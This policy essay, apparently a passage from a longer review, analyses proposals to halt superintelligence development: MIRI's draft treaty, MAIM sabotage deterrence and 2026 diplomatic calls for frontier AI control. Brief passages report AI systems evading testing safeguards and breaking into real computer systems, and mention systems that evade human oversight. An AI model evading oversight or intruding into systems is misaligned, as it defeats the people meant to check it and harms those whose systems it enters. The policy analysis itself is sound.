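The treaty's main limits are research thresholds measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Above 10²² FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand, let inspectors review the code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Existing models may receive at most another 10²³ FLOP of training. The upper limit is about a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

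Inspectors would enforce these limits by tracking chips. Signatories would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Inspectors would look for undeclared clusters in sales records, satellite images and electricity use. At declared sites, they would have to distinguish running existing models, which the treaty permits, from training new ones. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables are one safeguard. If the technical body decided that inspectors could not tell the difference, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

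An appendix estimates how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the banned amount of training, and when the authorities should have registered them:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

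The authorities would register all but the largest clusters at about the time each could finish a banned run. The last row fits badly with the treaty's 120-day deadline, which suggests that the draft expects small clusters to turn up late.

In a follow-up on cheating, MIRI guessed that the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 H100 chips would escape monitoring, though the number should fall as chips wear out. It thought this was probably too few to be a major concern. But by the appendix's arithmetic, 10,000 chips in one place could complete a run ten times the banned size in under two weeks. MIRI's conclusion therefore seems to depend on the hidden chips being scattered, or on someone noticing when a government gathers them.

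### Why the research ban is harder to verify

Limits on computing are not enough, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for five years, 16 chips could do the work of about 3,900 today. The treaty therefore restricts four kinds of research:

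- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
- ways of training across many scattered sites, or of evading the computing limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, remains legal if it does not advance general capabilities. The technical body decides which restricted research projects may continue under monitoring and which must stop. Signatories may not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research.

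Inspectors would have to detect violations mostly by watching people. They could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside companies that used to do AI research. Signatories would offer whistleblowers asylum. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. In a follow-up, MIRI gives what it calls a gut estimate that if the top 500 stopped, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate.

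Inspectors can count chips, but a research idea leaves much less evidence, and people can disagree about whether it falls under the ban. MIRI admits that it has no specific, workable definition of restricted research and has not settled on a way to verify the ban. A government accused of hiding 1,000 chips can open the building to inspectors, but it is much less clear how it could prove that a group of mathematicians is not working on training algorithms.

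Even perfect control of chips would leave most of this research possible. MIRI cites an early study in which about two-thirds of recent AI innovations were developed with less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide. The treaty is meant to catch such discoveries when a developer scales them up. Monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code is evidence of prohibited research. This check works only on monitored chips, and a cheating government would presumably use hidden ones.

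AI systems that do research would make the problem worse. The treaty allows owners to keep running existing models, which could carry out the prohibited research on permitted chips. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it unclear whether existing systems could contribute much to building superintelligence this way, but that judgement is now more than a year old. They also concede that controlling what models do after training would require more invasive measures.

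### From a suspicion to a penalty

Any signatory can accuse another of a breach by notifying the accused, the Director-General and the Council. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the Council to settle the matter or to order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's order, and meanwhile officials from another signatory may search people and vehicles leaving it. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the cyber or military measures in Article XII.

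Few of these steps are automatic:

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Answer a complaint within five days | Nobody; the treaty requires it |
| Halt and report a run discovered above the limit | Nobody; the treaty requires it |
| Order a challenge inspection | The Council, by consensus |
| Find a violation | The Council, by consensus |
| Impose sanctions | Each government, though the Council may call for them |
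| Use cyber or military means | Any signatory that chooses to |

Most of the automatic steps are obligations on the suspected party. Any measure that would hurt that party depends on a later decision. The draft's thresholds are much more precise than those in the middle-power agreement, but it does not assign a particular sanction to any of them. A government considering a breach could therefore calculate exactly when it would cross a threshold, but would have to guess the consequences.

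The consensus rule causes a more serious problem, because it lets the United States and China each block inspections of its own territory and any finding against it. The draft does not require a Council member to abstain in its own case. These inspections are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote.

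Each superpower would have to rely largely on its own intelligence about the other. The treaty helps by requiring the technical body to pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered, and by forbidding signatories to hide prohibited activities from satellites. These provisions make a breach easier to discover, but they give the Council no way to punish one of its own members.

### What Article XII permits

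Article XII gets around the veto by allowing a single signatory to take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that any state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. These can include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and force is a last resort. Except in emergencies, the signatory should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China also hold vetoes.

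Under the treaty's definitions, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is assumed to be aiming at superintelligence, so the accuser does not have to prove intent. A training run at twice the limit could therefore satisfy that part of the test, although bombing a data centre over it might still be disproportionate.

A government that acts must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime. The other signatories promise not to retaliate, including any whose own data centre has just been destroyed. It is hard to believe that a nuclear power would keep that promise.

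The Council reviews each action afterwards, but it needs consensus, so a member can block criticism of its own strike. In the version that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It*, the Council had to report its review to a conference of all signatories. The November draft drops that requirement, so smaller signatories lose a chance to object.

These rules make collective sanctions harder to trigger than an airstrike. The Council can call for sanctions only if it is unanimous, the rule least likely to produce a response in Aambø's voting model. One government can launch an airstrike on its own reading of the evidence, which makes false alarms most likely. According to its drafters, the treaty spells out this right to act because the whole agreement depends on deterrence. A target that doubts the Council would agree on sanctions still has to consider what its most frightened rival might do alone.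 But the risk of a mistaken attack also weakens the assurance that a state will be safe if it stays below the thresholds.

### States outside the treaty

The treaty applies Article XII to outsiders as well as signatories, but outsiders get no five-day hearing and have no duty to admit inspectors. Signatories can normally buy AI chips from one another, while the presumption is that the technical body will refuse sales to outsiders. Outsiders would also need its permission to buy most other advanced chips. They might still rent computing in signatories' data centres, where inspectors can see what the chips are doing. Signatories do not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they must either help with reasonable measures against them or avoid obstructing those measures.

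MIRI argues that such a coalition can hold even if some countries do not join, because so few companies make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Three South Korean and American firms dominate the special memory the chips need. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make modern AI chips, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. China's membership is especially valuable because China is trying to build the whole supply chain itself.

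Countries outside the treaty could still undermine it by attracting researchers, hosting laboratories that signatories had secretly moved abroad, or developing methods that need fewer chips. MIRI would discourage the first two by threatening arrest and by offering former AI developers paid jobs in safer research. It expects a country short of chips to need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage through better methods. Monitoring these countries is also expensive, particularly while there are many, so MIRI wants the large founding economies to pay most of the early costs.

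This argument is convincing for a small or medium-sized state, but much weaker for the two founders, which already own large numbers of chips. If one founder broke the treaty, the other would lose the partner it relied on to control outsiders.

### Withdrawal

A signatory may leave on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During those months, it must help the others make sure it cannot build dangerous AI, which in practice means destroying its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or sending them to places the Council approves. It remains subject to Article XII after it leaves.

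These terms mostly constrain a government that obeys them, even though they look severe. A state that follows them when it withdraws loses its AI industry, but it could instead keep its chips, with or without giving notice, until somebody takes them away. The terms do at least provide a warning, since a state that announces its withdrawal and then refuses to dismantle anything has revealed its plans. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

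They mention stronger arrangements that would take the decision away from a country leaving the treaty. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, make new chips depend on licences from several governments, or keep important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Any of these would make the commitment far more believable, because a country that broke it would lose its chips without a war. But each government would also give its main rival a way to shut down its AI industry during an unrelated crisis, and the draft leaves these arrangements out.

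### The comparison with wartime alliances

To explain why rivals might agree to the treaty, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares it to alliances between enemies who faced a greater danger. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. Such alliances have also justified enormous expense. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 per cent of annual output.

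The essay also concludes from the comparison that the coalition cannot rely on deterring people who believe they will win the race, and must make it impossible for them to build superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the commentary on Article XII, which treats deterrence as the core of the agreement. The two are consistent only if the threatened response would remove the offender's ability to build superintelligence. Of the measures in the draft, seizing or destroying chips comes closest to doing so.

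The author admits that superintelligence is a less clear and less external threat than a hostile army. The second difference seems to me more damaging to members' trust, because each founder could build the superintelligence that the coalition exists to prevent. Stalin could betray his allies by making a separate peace with Hitler, but he could not create the threat himself by working faster than they did. The treaty might also have to last for decades. By the essay's own dates, its longest alliance, between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, lasted ten years, and the essay describes it as brief and uneasy.

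### Binding a superpower, and the dash

A superpower might refuse to sign because it would be giving up its lead with no safe way to recover it. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a discouraging precedent. The United States offered to give up its atomic weapons once an international authority controlled the technology, with no veto to protect violators, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The MIRI draft makes signing easier by keeping the veto, but this weakens the Council's power to act against its two most important members.

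The authors accept that the United States would lose its technological lead, but argue mainly that leaders who understood the danger would still want the treaty and would tolerate very intrusive inspections to get it. MIRI's follow-up calls this "verification at gunpoint", meaning that frightened governments would threaten to destroy any AI infrastructure they could not check. That may be a fair prediction about leaders who share MIRI's fears, but it does not explain what would keep the treaty in force if a later president or party leader did not share them.

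MIRI itself raises the possibility of a dash, in which a state races to superintelligence because it expects to finish before anyone can stop it. Other states would probably try sabotage. But if they had chips of their own and doubted that sabotage would work, they might abandon the treaty and race too.

Whether a government should keep to the treaty depends on how likely it thinks superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one government is rushing to build superintelligence, and a second can either keep to the treaty and try to stop it, or join the race with an even chance of finishing first. The second government considers a rival's victory and a catastrophe equally bad. If it sees no risk of catastrophe, it should keep to the treaty only when the chance of stopping the rival is above 50 per cent. That threshold falls to 45 per cent if it thinks superintelligence has a 10 per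 cent chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it, and to 5 per cent if it thinks the chance is 90 per cent.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. That risk might persuade them to sign, but in this example it barely changes what they do once a rival has started to dash. MIRI replies that inspections, chip controls and the threat of sabotage would expose a dash and make it a losing bet. That is plausible for a country with few chips, but a founder could start with its declared data centres, and a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run a thousand times the banned size in about four months.

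The authors considered a stricter treaty that would dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. They estimate that a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity for a dash, giving other states plenty of time to intervene. They decided against it because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI. With the chips still in place, other states might have only months to intervene, and sanctions rarely work that quickly.

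## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government with only months to stop a rival's AI project may decide to attack it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a system of deterrence on that prospect, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because neither would survive. Under MAIM, a state does not try to build superintelligence because it expects a rival to disable the project before it succeeds.

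Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's AI project is dangerous whether or not the rival can control what it builds, because a controlled system may give the rival a decisive advantage and an uncontrolled one may threaten everyone. They conclude that a threatened state would rather sabotage the project than wait. They think the AI superpowers are already in this position and only have to recognise it for the deterrent to work.

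The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas a state would have to sabotage an AI project before anyone used the result. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That precedent is less reassuring, since those efforts came to include air strikes in 2025.

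### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank a threatened state's options from mild to severe. The last column below is a rough judgement of what the target would notice.

| Step | What it involves | Would the target know? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finding out how far the project has got | Usually not |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly making the project fail or perform badly | Perhaps not, since it can look like an ordinary fault |
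| Open cyberattack | Visibly disrupting a data centre or its power supply | Yes, though perhaps not who did it |
| Physical attack | Destroying a data centre or its power plant | Yes |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening or attacking things unrelated to AI | Yes |

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. It recommends that governments explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war. It also recommends building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them. Inspections would help a worried state tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

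### How it differs from a treaty

MAIM has no agreed threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues give one example of research worth deterring, the "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. That is a research threshold, but each state decides for itself whether a rival has crossed it. The draft treaty's Article XII also lets a state use force unilaterally, but only after common limits have established what counts as a breach.

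Rivals also don't decide jointly whether to attack. A project's developers can expect an attack if any one rival considers the project an unacceptable risk. This resembles the one-vote rule in Aambø's model. That rule makes a response most likely, but it also produces the most false alarms.

The state that attacks faces the retaliation alone, while every other threatened state gains from the result. This makes the response less certain than the one-vote comparison suggests. Suppose three states each value stopping a project at 20 units, any one of them can stop it, and the one that acts loses 5 units to retaliation. A state alone in this position would act, but each of the three would rather leave it to another. If they decide separately and reason alike, each holds back half the time, and in one case in eight nobody acts. The number of threatened rivals is therefore a poor guide to how much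 the state running the project has to fear.

### Whether a rival can see the project in time

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The target must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the threshold. The threatening state must be able to monitor that threshold and explain it, and must be able and willing to respond. The penalty must outweigh the gain, and the target must care about costs and benefits. Abecassis thinks MAIM's main weakness is its thresholds.

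A recursion would leave little time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even if automated research were only ten times faster, a decade of AI development could fit into a year. At that speed, if a rival took two months to discover the project and agree on a response, the project would have made 20 months' worth of progress at the ordinary pace. Abecassis adds that some people expect a recursion to move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. He regards the deployment of automated researchers as the last possible point to react.

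Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. If it turns out to be faster, states could use the same monitoring to enforce earlier thresholds. They also note that security at most AI laboratories is lax and that intelligence agencies would readily spy on rivals.

Delaney's review of the dispute, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that MAIM depends on AI progressing at an intermediate speed. If progress is too fast, China may not notice an American breakthrough in time. If it is too slow, China can keep up and has no reason to attack. Delaney thinks progress over months or years would probably give China time to respond. But he also observes that influential people in China tend to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, and spying is of limited use if the government doesn't believe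 the reports.

Inspections would help, but it is not obvious how a state would get them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand access. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see. It could threaten other assets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would amount to blackmail, and he thinks states would have good reason to resist.

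According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), rivals must be able to detect and disrupt a project before it gets dangerously far ahead. More monitoring helps them act sooner, and dismantling data centres or chip factories slows the project down. But if AI systems can already automate research, a project may get dangerously far ahead very quickly, even with few chips. States might then have to delete those systems and return to weaker ones, and it would be hard to check that they had.

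### Whether sabotage would delay it enough

Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than slow a project down. Developers watch their training runs closely and can restart from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both down. No amount of sabotage, including physical attack, halted the research. He admits that the sample is small.

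A project slowed by sabotage may still win. Suppose a project needs a year of undisturbed work, and every six months a rival's attack costs it three months of progress. The project then takes about two years. If both sides do this to each other, whichever was ahead probably stays ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about what sabotage can achieve. Frontier development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to hide, and they believe powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state could shield its data centres by building them underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this takes three to five times as long. They also propose that states agree not to shield their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 kept both superpowers vulnerable to nuclear retaliation.

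The agreement would also have to cover digital defences, which laboratories need for ordinary security. Barnett and Scher note that laboratories would need enough protection to keep terrorists out, but not so much that rival governments could no longer spy on and sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that once projects can resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles is left, and the standoff becomes dangerously unstable.

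Even reliable sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, object that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged. Either way, it ends up without superintelligence, so the threat adds little beyond the wasted investment. By the deterrence condition given earlier, if the prize is worth nine times that investment, sabotage must have at least a 90 per cent chance of success. Wider hostilities would raise the penalty, but Abecassis warns that relying on them would make the arrangement much more dangerous.

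Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research. It may also avoid the methods its rivals fear most. If it continues after several warnings, its rivals learn more about its intentions. These are real benefits, but they make MAIM a way to slow a determined state rather than deter it.

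### Whether a state would risk war

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. He uses China as the threatened state and the United States as the leader, though the roles could be reversed.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
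| China then sabotages American AI, delaying it by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives a chance of about one in four. They are personal judgements, but they show how a result can be unlikely even when each step towards it is fairly likely.

The main reason to doubt the second claim is that China would fear escalation. Cyberattacks are already common, but nuclear powers have avoided major direct conflict with each other, and missile strikes on American data centres would be far outside current norms. Washington might also have promised in advance to retaliate, and there is some demand for such a promise. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts what would do most to protect AI systems, and their top priority was a national strategy to deter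 foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. If the United States adopted such a strategy and China believed it, China would be less willing to carry out the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that norms will adapt once governments understand the danger, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard a bid for dominance through superintelligence as close to an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. A threatened government may well agree, but whether there is a war depends on how the government whose data centre was attacked reacts, and that government probably won't see the attack as self-defence.

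The ladder gives both sides a chance to stop. China has issued many "final warnings" and done little to back them up, so Delaney thinks the United States might mistake a threat for a bluff, and that small attacks could show China was serious before anything worse happened. However, the covert steps are poor warnings, because a developer may blame faulty software for the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in this ambiguity, since training runs are unpredictable and a failed one need not look like sabotage.

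### Advancing in steps too small to answer

Abecassis and Delaney both raise the problem of Schelling's wading child, which they call "salami slicing". Abecassis expects AI's usefulness to researchers to grow smoothly, so there may be no particular day when research becomes automated and an attack seems justified.

A threatened state can try to answer small steps with small responses. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even if all other communication fails, the state can use early acts of sabotage to signal that its rival has crossed a line. I think this is the strongest reply to the objection, because a government that would never bomb a data centre over a slight increase in automation might still authorise a minor cyberattack. But the rival can then decide to accept a minor cyberattack in order to take the next step. To prevent this, the threatened state has to make its responses more severe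 as the steps accumulate, and at some point it faces the large decision it was trying to avoid.

### Clear or vague thresholds

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney mentions Russian aircraft near NATO territory, which are more cautious because they risk being shot at, even though there is no exact rule for when that would happen. Hendrycks and Khoja add that law often relies on imprecise words like "reasonable". But they accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), are too vague to be useful.

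These examples are weaker than they look. The power grid may have survived for other reasons, such as the fear of an ordinary military response. A blackout or an aircraft crossing a border is also visible, whereas the automation of research is gradual and mostly hidden. The word "reasonable" works in law because a court eventually decides what it means, but nobody has that role between the United States and China.

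Suppose a rival will respond once AI systems do a certain share of a laboratory's research. If the rival announces a threshold of 75 per cent, the laboratory can safely go to 74. If the rival says only that the threshold is between 50 and 100, and the laboratory considers every point equally likely, going to 74 carries a 48 per cent risk. The vague threshold therefore discourages research that the clear one allows. But if the laboratory advances one point at a time, its first step appears to carry a risk of only about 2 per cent. If it wrongly concludes that the threshold must be near 90, it will cross the real one unintentionally.

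The threatening government has its own reasons to prefer a vague threshold. If it announces a threshold of 75 per cent and does nothing at 76, everyone can see that it broke its word, and its later threats become less credible. With a vague threshold, it can let the same event pass without admitting that it broke its word. But the target knows this and may count on a lenient interpretation, as Schelling thought the Soviets did in Berlin.

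A proposal for European states to start a multi-sovereign version of MAIM favours thresholds that are ambiguous but justifiable. France, the United Kingdom and other willing countries would warn that certain developments outside a cooperative framework threaten everyone's security, such as AI systems that automate much of AI research or a lack of openness about how a country uses its computing power. The warnings would not name any country, and responses would start with measures such as market restrictions. Because the thresholds are ambiguous, governments would not have to escalate automatically to protect their credibility. Explaining the danger beforehand is supposed to make any later intervention look like self-defence.

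In the longer term, an international body would control most advanced computing, and a large minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off a dangerous project. Individual states could still use force if someone took control of the body. This adds a joint decision that ordinary MAIM lacks, but only once the leading AI states have agreed to hand over most of their chips. Until then, the European states would be making vague threats against much stronger countries, including an ally that many of them depend on for defence.

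Governments can limit some of the confusion by being more precise in private than in public. If officials agree beforehand which evidence would justify which response, they won't have to invent a policy during a crisis, and they can still avoid telling a rival exactly how far it may go. But the rival could still guess wrong about where the limit is. I would therefore make the threshold as clear as possible and be vague only about the response. Abecassis recommends setting the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where outsiders can see what is happening. He acknowledges that this would also delay some of AI's benefits.

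### Making it safe to stop

Under MAIM, assurance means that a state that stops short of the threshold can count on its ordinary data centres being safe and its rivals holding back too. Delaney thinks if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI. But the country that is ahead when research slows still has its lead. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them.

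Patell and Guest examine whether a leading state could earn that trust. Under what they call a strategy of restraint, the United States would keep developing AI but commit not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it gained the power to do so. They describe two obstacles besides the weakness of ordinary signals. First, the promise must bind a country much more powerful than the one making it. A financial loss that would hurt the United States today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. Second, governments change. An adversary may believe the current president but still worry about the next one, or about how great power might change the current president's intentions.

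The United States could now appoint officials with a record of restraint, give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action, or require AI developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their systems should behave. None would be enough alone. The last would fall short because developers can't yet make a system refuse forbidden requests reliably, and anyone with full access to it can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse.

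Removing the ability to exploit a lead would be more convincing, but it is very hard. An AI system that could not design weapons might still make discoveries that lead to them, or help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, which would need a reliable way to recognise aggression.

Their most practical speculative idea is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. If the third party held money, the United States could wait until it got the money back and then attack. Computer chips might work better. A host could seize or destroy them after a violation, as with the third-country data centres that Scher and colleagues considered. Until then, American developers could use the chips remotely, so the host would never have to return them.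 There would have to be enough chips to matter to a country with a decisive advantage. Such a country might also be able to take them back by force, though it would have to move against the host and the victim at the same time.

Imperfect restraint may be enough to prevent an attack if the adversary is uncertain. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get one first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The overall risk is 12.5 per cent. If China would start a preventive war at anything above 10 per cent, reassurance that lowered the last estimate to 30 per cent would reduce the overall risk to 7.5 per cent and avoid the war. Patell and Guest give no such figures, but they think modest measures might help for this reason. They also warn that special rules for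 AI-derived weapons could suggest that the United States expects to have such weapons soon, though they think the reassurance would probably outweigh the alarm.

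## The 2026 call for control of frontier AI models

Governments have so far promised much less than any of these proposals would require. The closest they have come is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a short statement that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September 2026. The full text is on the Finnish president's website.

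The signatories point to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. They ask companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The signatories do not ask anyone to stop or slow research, as DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* points out.

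The 22 original signatories were Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*. The United States and China did not sign, and Britain and France were not among the original signatories. In *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), Chatham House says the signatories are arguably all middle powers and calls the statement "just a call to action".

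By rough arithmetic, the 20 countries produce about 15 per cent of world output and have about 6 per cent of the world's people. If von der Leyen's signature counted for the whole European Union, the shares would rise to about a quarter of output and a little under a tenth of population. The group would then meet the economic condition in the middle-power agreement but fall well short of the population condition.

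The United States stayed out deliberately. The day after the launch, President Trump told the UN that the United States would reject any global scheme to control AI, and a day later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke against new structures of global governance. reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which summarises interviews by the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that the countries pressing hardest for controls mostly use AI and do not host the leading AI companies. Stubb would like a body inside the UN similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but he told Politico that he would keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN would run it.

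### What a meeting would add

Measured against the five parts of a threshold commitment, the call is strongest on detection:

| Part | What the call offers |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Capability thresholds, none of them named |
| Detection | Independent testing, shared incident reports, and an institution to help with verification |
| Matched response | A meeting of states |
| Trigger rule | None |
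| Division of costs | None |

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement binds nobody and that governments would still have to negotiate the details.

A meeting does the violator almost no harm and lets it keep everything it has gained, so even a guaranteed meeting would not deter a breach. Capability thresholds add to the problem, because the system would already exist by the time governments met to discuss it.

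A meeting could still help a coalition that already had penalties, because a shared finding that a breach had occurred would give each government less excuse to wait for the others. But this depends on who can call the meeting. Letting any member call one would invite false alarms, but if every member had to agree, one could block the meeting to protect its own laboratories. The IAEA model would not solve this problem either, because its board reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China hold vetoes.

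### From September to November

Støre and Stubb held an online meeting on 28 October with leaders from 31 countries. In a joint statement afterwards, reported in Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, Støre said the participants agreed that governments could not ignore warnings about AI's risks. Experts from interested countries would study how to make AI use safer and discuss possible international mechanisms.

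Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most concrete proposal, a pilot scheme in which countries would report AI failures and near misses to one another, as airlines do. Reports of near misses would be useful evidence because they reveal dangerous behaviour before it does harm. They would also make a coalition less dependent on a single ally's intelligence. But Wong's purpose was to learn from failures. Companies may report less if they expect their reports to trigger sanctions, so a coalition that wanted both to learn from failures and to impose sanctions would probably have to keep the two systems separate.

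On 9 November, President Macron announced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which names the September statement among the efforts it builds on. Six states signed: France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had also signed the September statement, but the other 15 of its 20 signatory countries did not sign the Paris Call. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions but that the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

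The Paris signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies also agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. One aim is "to formulate collective responses to emerging threats". This is closer to a matched response than anything in the September text, but it leaves the responses to be worked out later. Stanciuc found no shared risk limits in the declaration, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or system of sanctions in the French announcement.

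Britain took part in Paris but did not sign, and plans to raise AI standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027. On 12 November its AI minister and his Norwegian counterpart issued a *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which the Cabinet Office published. The two countries will explore sharing methods for testing advanced models and cooperating on computing and defence. The statement sets no thresholds or penalties.

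### Two earlier promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the European Union had already promised to agree on the thresholds at which an AI system's risks would become severe without safeguards. Their examples included a system that evades human oversight or helps non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons. The signatories listed in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* include the United States but not China. Companies separately pledged to set their own thresholds.

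Two and a half years later, the governments' promise had produced no shared thresholds for the Paris signatories to adopt. The Paris text lists the companies' Seoul pledges among its foundations but leaves out the ministers' statement. Nine of the countries whose leaders signed the September call had also signed in Seoul, so they had promised in 2024 to set thresholds together. In 2026 they were asking the UN to explore an institution that would act when someone crossed a threshold. The United States had gone from signing to open opposition under a different president. This reversal gives other governments a reason to doubt any commitment that the next election could undo.

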